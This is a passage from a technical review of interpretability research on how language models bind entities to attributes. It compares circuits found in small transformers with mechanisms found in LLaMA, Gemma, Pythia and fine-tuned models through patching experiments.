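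Results from Pythia may not carry over to newer models either. Across 29 language models, the median limit was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for more recent ones. The newer models differ in several ways, including their data and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. With a finer measurement on models of up to three billion parameters, the researchers found that size predicted capacity but found no separate effect of the newer training methods. This negative result is weak because only three of the 11 models were recent.

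A second implementation of the Pythia 1.4B experiment, with separate analysis code and a single layer fixed in advance, gave much higher accuracies. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, and the model's own accuracy reached 61.0% instead of 32.3%. The gap between the two again grew during training, which supports the main finding, but the absolute accuracies depend on details of the test.

The second experiment also found no detectable difference between when the probe started to improve and when the model's answers did. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so the results don't show exactly when it started to improve. The evidence therefore supports a growing gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers, but not a stage when the binding is present but the model doesn't use it.

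### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on more specialized data. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined whether this creates a new binding circuit or improves an existing one. They compared Llama-7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt described seven boxes with sentences like "The apple is in box F" and ended with "Box F contains the".

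Using patching, the researchers identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, which form four groups:

1. Structure Reader heads work at the first mention of F and collect information about its sentence.
2. Position Detector heads bring information about the position of the right object to the F in the query.
3. Position Transmitter heads pass this position on to the last token.
4. Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it.

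Interventions support the roles of the last three groups. They showed no clear effect for the Structure Readers, whose description is based on their attention patterns.

To see whether these heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
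|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. The original circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning and became more accurate in Goat and FLoat, but it didn't account for their full performance. When the researchers searched for circuits in these two models directly, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads performed the same functions. In this case, fine-tuning appears to have strengthened and extended a circuit built during pretraining.

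The researchers also copied head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, but these heads carry the answer itself, so the improvement could have started at any earlier step. Replacing the outputs of the Position Transmitters also raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that fine-tuning improved the position signal before the model retrieved the object. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show when during fine-tuning the additional heads joined.

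The benefit of arithmetic training may also depend on the wording of the task. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested Llama-7B and FLoat on sentences like "Box 0 contains the car", followed by instructions that add, remove or move objects. On boxes whose contents never changed, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama 97.9%, the reverse of their order in Prakash and colleagues' study. The question here repeats the wording of the description, so a model can answer by continuing the earlier phrase. Prakash and colleagues had changed the word order to prevent this. On boxes whose contents had changed, the two models scored 5.9% and 4.3%, no better than a random baseline.

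Training on code gave clearer gains. Kim and colleagues compared Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B were consistently better at tracking boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were minor for the smallest Llama 2 model and for Gemma. Code may help because writing a correct program requires keeping track of each variable. But the base models weren't trained further on an equal amount of ordinary text, so part of the gain could come from longer training. Tracking changes also requires more than binding, since the model has to replace an old pairing with a new one.

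Training a model to follow instructions can improve binding quickly. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that fine-tuning OLMo-2 7B on example responses reduced its errors on 400 prompts from 194 to 58, and two further training stages reduced them only to 48. Their measure of the model's capacity stayed at 16 pairs throughout. That measure compares a model's accuracy with its own accuracy on one pair and uses widely spaced list lengths, so a model can become more accurate without its measured capacity changing.

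Training on code does not always help. The same researchers tested checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model that was learning to write code by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful programs. Its accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. This is a single training run, and the model learned from rewards for its own programs, while the models that Kim and colleagues tested learned from a large body of existing code.

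## Whether small-model circuits match those in pretrained language models

Since 2023, researchers have studied binding in pretrained language models, mostly by swapping activations between prompts and checking how the answers change. These models are too large for the weight-by-weight analysis that works in a two-layer transformer, so any comparison with the small circuits has to be based on what each model stores, where it stores it and how it retrieves it.

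### Where the model stores the link

According to Feng and Steinhardt, a model that reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand marks each pair with a shared binding ID. They write the vectors at the k-th entity e and the k-th attribute a as

Γ_E(e, k) and Γ_A(a, k)

where k is the tag. Neither vector needs to contain the other member of the pair. In the two-step lookup circuit of small transformers, by contrast, the vector at the value contains a copy of the key itself, so it would be Γ_A(a, e).

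Two of their experiments on LLaMA-30B can distinguish these arrangements, although the researchers did not design them for this comparison. In one, they replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in a prompt about other people, while keeping the rest of the context fixed. When asked about Alice, the model then favored the new country's capital. If the vector at a country stored a person's name, the new vector would contain the wrong name, and no country's vector would match a question about Alice.

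In the other experiment, they swapped the tags on the two people but left the vectors at the countries unchanged, and the model's answers switched. The second head of a two-step lookup circuit matches the question against the vectors at the values, so a change at the earlier mention of a key should not affect it. On lists of two, LLaMA-30B therefore seems to depend on a kind of link that the simplest small circuits lack. The positional circuit in Buzeta and colleagues' text-only models is a better match. In that circuit, the queried colour attends to its earlier mention and copies that mention's place in the list, so the circuit should reproduce both results.

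*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complex mechanism in Llama-3-70B. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink a number for its order within its category. It copies the numbers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which also has its own number as the second drink.

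If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers in two lookups, which the paper calls lookbacks:

1. The last token fetches the order numbers of Carla and the cup, matches them against the copies stored at "coffee", and retrieves the number "second drink".
2. It then uses this number to find the second drink and copies the word itself.

When the researchers patched the last token's vector between layers 34 and 52, the model named a drink that was the right answer to neither prompt, so the vector must have contained a pointer to a drink rather than the answer itself. From about layer 56, the same patch carried over the other prompt's answer. The researchers measured each effect on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

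Small models also store the link at the later member of a pair. In Wu and colleagues' model, for example, the representation of the token to the right of the equals sign encodes the name of the variable on the left. But this similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because with a causal mask, the later member is the first position that can combine information about both.

The lookback paper argues that its mechanism differs fundamentally from an induction head, because the model copies the same reference both to the place that holds the answer and to the place that needs it. But some small models do something similar. Exoo and colleagues' addition model copies the variables' names to the equals sign and matches them there against copies stored beside the numbers. The more important difference is in what the models copy. A small model can read a variable's name directly from the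 question, while Llama has to look back to Carla's first mention to get her position as the second character.

Pretrained models match the small-model circuits more closely on longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped the information stored at the listed items in Gemma 2 2B and found that each item carries its partner's name as well as its place in the list. The model used both kinds of information from layers 12 to 19. So at least one pretrained model stores a key beside its value, as the small lookup circuits do, but it also uses list position.

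### What serves as the retrieval key

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a binding ID is simply a position. LLaMA's rotary position embeddings are not part of the residual stream, which let them change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. When they gradually swapped the positions of the two people, the answers barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect that favored whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

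The model therefore doesn't use the country's token position to find the right one when it reaches the question. But it had already computed the tags while reading the list, and they moved with the vectors, so the test can't show whether a tag itself encodes "first" or "second".

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such an order number directly. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the queried box's name from many prompts and computed the directions in which these vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of the boxes' letters.

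The researchers then pushed the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The model answered "stone" after one step and "map" after two. Further steps moved the answer down the list, but not evenly. In this example, the third step gave "map" again and the fourth skipped an item. Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B had a similar direction.

To rule out token position, they put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the list, which shifts every token in the list but leaves the order of the items unchanged. The values along the direction still followed the order and had almost no correlation with the size of the shift. The model seems to count items rather than tokens.

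Feng and Steinhardt's results fit an order scale quite well. They found that new tags made by adding and subtracting existing ones often worked too, but that the model could not distinguish two pairs whose tags were too close together. A scale on which "second" lies between "first" and "third" would behave this way.

An order number alone does not show that two things belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote their sentences so that an object and a box appeared near each other without being related, with the coffee and Box Z "scattered around", and the order values of the objects and boxes were still strongly correlated. Matching order numbers gives the right answer only if the first object goes with the first box, the second with the second, and so on. The pairs line up this way in all five of Feng and Steinhardt's main tasks.

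A better test would be a prompt with crossed pairs, such as "Alice and Bob live in France and Thailand, but Bob is the one in France." If Bob and France shared a tag here, the tag would have to be more than each word's place among the people or the countries. Under the lookback account, the model could handle such a prompt by storing Bob's number at "France", even though France's own number is different. For ordinary lists, the simplest reading of the evidence is that binding IDs are mostly order numbers. But Dai and colleagues examined only the vectors in the question, so they did not show how the model assigns these numbers while reading the list.

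Models retrieve items by position less reliably as lists grow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran their patching test for position, content and direct pointers on nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of items. At the beginning and end of a 20-group list, position almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring places in the list, which suggests that the models' position information was only approximate there.

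The researchers summarized this behaviour in a formula for the score of the i-th item:

Yᵢ = w_P N(i; p, σ²) + w_L [i = l] + w_R [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places indicated by position, content and the direct pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights fitted to the data. Position therefore raises the scores of the item at p and those near it, while content and the direct pointer each raise the score of a single item.

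For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual output probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract refers to this similarity, not to the share of individual answers the formula predicts. The comparison used averages over 150 interventions for each combination of places, which smooths out differences between prompts.

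Of the alternatives tested, a rule that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. The blurred positional signal alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting position be imprecise, and the rest comes from adding the other two keys.

The clean order tags found in earlier work may be typical of short lists rather than of binding in general. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, and the belief stories have two characters, so every item is at or next to an end of the list, where binding by position works best.

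Among the small models, Buzeta and colleagues' text-only models relied on position, while Wu and colleagues' model matched variable names. A mixture like Gemma's is less common in models trained on a single synthetic task, although Buzeta and colleagues' noise-trained models had a partial one. This difference more likely comes from the irregularity of ordinary text than from model size, since Enouen and Galhotra's much smaller language models also used all three keys.

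Synthetic prompts also leave out the unrelated text that usually separates facts in a document. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups and found that content lost influence as the filler grew, while position gained some. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Studying a small model trained only on compact lists therefore gives little indication of how retrieval changes when filler separates the facts.

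### Whether the tag is abstract and carries over between tasks

If a tag is abstract, an experimenter should be able to change it without changing the word it is attached to. Feng and Steinhardt tested a simple version of this idea, in which the model adds the tag to the word's own vector:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f represents the word and b the tag. The difference between two tags is then the average vector at the second item minus the average vector at the first, because the words average out over many prompts. They estimated these differences from 500 samples. By adding the difference to one vector and subtracting it from the other, they could exchange the tags of two items. This table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original pairing:

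| Tags exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 99% | 100% |
| the countries | 0% | 3% |
| the people | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging the tags on only one side reversed the pairs, and exchanging them on both sides restored the pairs. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The accuracies include a correction for the model's general preference for some answers, such as countries later in the list.

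The new pairings also carried over to a harder task, in which LLaMA-65B had to work out which capital a person lives in and then find the colour that the prompt associates with residents of that city. Swapping the tags on one side reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping them on both sides almost restored it.

Tags from one task often worked in another. The researchers erased the tags in a three-person version of the capitals task and replaced them with tags measured elsewhere:

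| Source of the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| the capitals task itself | 88% |
| all people listed before all countries | 87% |
| people and foods | 80% |
| colours and shapes | 71% |
| people and short biographies | 47% |
| random vectors | 31% |
| no replacement | 30% |

Guessing would score 33%. The low score for biographies is unsurprising, because each attribute is a whole sentence and the method changes the vector at a single token.

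In the second row's task, the prompt has the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so the members of a pair are in different parts of the sentence and a previous-token head could not link them. Tags that work both here and in the ordinary capitals task can't depend on the two members being neighbours. They could still be order numbers, though, since the members of a pair have the same position in their respective lists.

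Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, and exchanging the tags worked better in larger models. Li and Webb's transformers reached a 100% flip rate on pairs with about as many parameters as the smaller Pythia models. So if small Pythia models lack such tags, their size alone is unlikely to be the reason.

Li and Webb exchanged average vectors at the last token, while Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags on the listed items. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that the small model tags the items. Li and Webb also trained each model on a single task, so they could not test whether a tag transfers between tasks. Training one small transformer on several list formats at once, and moving tags between the formats, would test this.

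One multiple-choice task revealed another mechanism. The prompt assigns letters to two options, such as C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and then asks for the letter that fits a film review. LLaMA-30B could not handle this format, but Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, could. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option from a prompt with the letters swapped reversed Tulu-13B's answers almost completely.

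Both prompts had the same option words in the same order, so their binding IDs would have matched, and copying the vectors across should have changed nothing. The vectors must have contained the letters themselves. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It resembles the small lookup circuit more than their main mechanism does, because the later item stores a copy of the earlier one. But the model matches the review with an option and returns the stored letter, while an induction head matches the stored copy and returns the token beside it.

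### How many components take part

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, searched LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch a variable's value. Each prompt assigned numbers to x and y and asked for the result of combining them, for example their sum. The researchers trained a mask to select a small set of components from the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs, and patched only what these components add at the last token. The set had to meet two requirements:

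1. If the patch comes from a prompt with a different x, the answer should change to match the new x.
2. If the patch comes from a prompt with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same.

The second requirement excludes components that carry the answer to the calculation. Without it, the search selected ten MLPs, nearly all in the last third of the model, which probably carried that answer. With both requirements, it selected nine attention heads, all between layers 11 and 19, and one MLP. On new prompts with addition and subtraction, this set met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. It did at least as well with multiplication, which was not used in the search.

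LLaMA-13B seems to fetch a number before it calculates, using the same heads for different operations. Exoo and colleagues' two-layer model also looks up its numbers before its MLP adds them. But the search for LLaMA-13B's heads covered only the last step of the lookup, and it did not show how they identify the right number or which components stored x beside it.

For this reason, we can't compare the nine heads directly with counts for whole circuits. The 72-head circuit that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues found in the smaller Llama-7B includes several earlier steps. Exoo and colleagues' small model has two heads in total. Wu and colleagues identified eight of their model's 96 heads, and these only carry the digit along the chain.

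The search method also affects the number of heads found. Davies and colleagues pushed their search toward smaller sets of heads until performance suffered, and about ten heads was the smallest set that still performed well. Such a search can leave out heads that do the same job as a selected one, like the spare induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small networks. A larger count may therefore reflect more spare copies rather than a more complicated mechanism.

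Pretrained models of about the same size don't always use the same parts either. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models on prompts in which two people each live in a different city. OLMo 1B gave the correct city as its first choice 79% of the time and OLMoE 91%, and in both models previous-token heads were the most important type for the task. Pythia 1B did so 49% of the time, although it ranked the correct city above the other one in 73% of prompts. The five heads that stood out in Pythia attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and mostly attended to the start of the text.

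Previous-token heads are important in two of the models, as they are in the small lookup circuit, but they don't necessarily have the same function. The token before each city is only "in", so the heads may be part of a longer route, perhaps one that passes the name along the sentence, or they may help the model recognize the repeated phrase "lives in".

### Three types of head, of which one matches

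The clearest mismatch comes from a task that is nearly the same in both kinds of model. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B random English words arranged as two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an incomplete third. For example, after `p q p` and `r s r`, the correct completion of `t u` is `t`. The model got 95% of such prompts right.

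By patching individual heads, the researchers identified three types that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads work at the last token of each complete example. They attend to the earlier token that matches it and record that token's place in the example, so both p and r become instances of "A".
- Symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last tokens of the complete examples and predict that another A should follow.
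- Retrieval heads attend to the token that plays the role of A in the incomplete example, which is t, and copy it as the answer.

All three types appear necessary. Removing the strongest heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the weakest heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

The symbolic induction heads in Llama-3-70B are mostly not the same heads as ordinary induction heads, so the model doesn't bind tokens to roles simply by reusing the heads that copy repeated text. A head's score on this task had a correlation of only 0.13 with its tendency to continue repeated sequences. The correlation was 0.82 with a measure of function vectors, which are compact representations of the task the examples demonstrate. The first two types of head also retained some information about the specific tokens, so their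 representation of "A" is not completely abstract.

Li and Webb's small transformers developed only the first type, in the three first-layer heads that recognize the rule. In place of the other two types, the models stored both tokens of the incomplete example in separate subspaces at the last position. The later layers then rotated these so that the correct token reached the part of the vector that determines the output.

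The small model collects both candidates and then selects one, while Llama first identifies the role it needs and then fetches a single token. The evidence for the rotation is less direct than the evidence for Llama's heads. It comes from plots of the vectors' main directions and from linear probes, which decode a token's role in layers 0 to 4 and the correct answer in layers 7 to 11.

Differences in the training task, as well as model size, could explain the mismatch. Li and Webb gave their models one complete example instead of two, so there was no series of examples to continue. The two candidates were also always the fourth and fifth tokens, so a model could easily collect both without searching. Li and Webb themselves suggest that the missing heads might form if a model had to learn more rules and was less certain which one applied. Training small models on many rules, with several examples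 at varying positions, would test both explanations.

In Li and Webb's pair task, where the attribute could be in either of two earlier positions, the small transformers did use attention heads to retrieve it. The lack of such heads in the pattern task may therefore be due more to that task than to the models' small size.

### Similar algorithms and similar parts

Two models can follow the same algorithm with different parts. In the pattern task, both models recognize an abstract role in the example and use it to choose a token, so their algorithms agree at a general level even though one model lacks two of the three types of head. Models can also use similar parts in different algorithms, as with the content-matching heads in Buzeta and colleagues' positional circuit.

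*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a reason not to read too much into differences between circuits' components. It used an automatic search to find circuits for copying a sequence in Pythia models of five sizes, with prompts from four frequency bands. Each band produced a structurally different circuit, but the connections that appeared in at least three of the four circuits recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The connections found for one band also worked almost as well for the others, so most of the differences did not reflect different mechanisms. The paper studied only copying, however, and algorithms for retrieval from a list of pairs have more room to differ.

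A direct test would run the same intervention on the same prompts in both kinds of model. This has already happened in part for the retrieval key, since Buzeta and colleagues used interventions to compare position with content in their small models and in Qwen. It is the storage of the link that still needs a matched comparison. The two main candidates predict different answers to a question about the first key in a list of two pairs:

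| Change to the stored vectors | If each value stores its key's name | If key and value share an order tag |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first value's vector with the one from the same place in a list with other keys | no clear answer | the new value |
| Exchange the tags at the two keys' earlier mentions | the first value | the second value |
| Exchange the key names stored at the two values | the second value | the first value |

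Feng and Steinhardt made the first two changes in LLaMA-30B, and the results fit an order tag. Wu and colleagues made a version of the third in their small model, and the results fit a stored name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found effects of both stored names and order in Gemma 2 2B. But these experiments used different prompts, numbers of items and ways of isolating a name or a tag, so we can't tell how much of the contrast between LLaMA-30B and the small model is due to the models themselves.

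The small models of Wu and colleagues and of Buzeta and colleagues would suit such a comparison because they use rotary position embeddings, as LLaMA and Pythia do. With these models, an experimenter could also repeat the test that moves vectors to new positions. This would be harder in Li and Webb's transformers, whose vectors also contain position. The comparison should include lists of both two and 20 pairs, because a pretrained model may resemble one small circuit on short lists and another on long ones.
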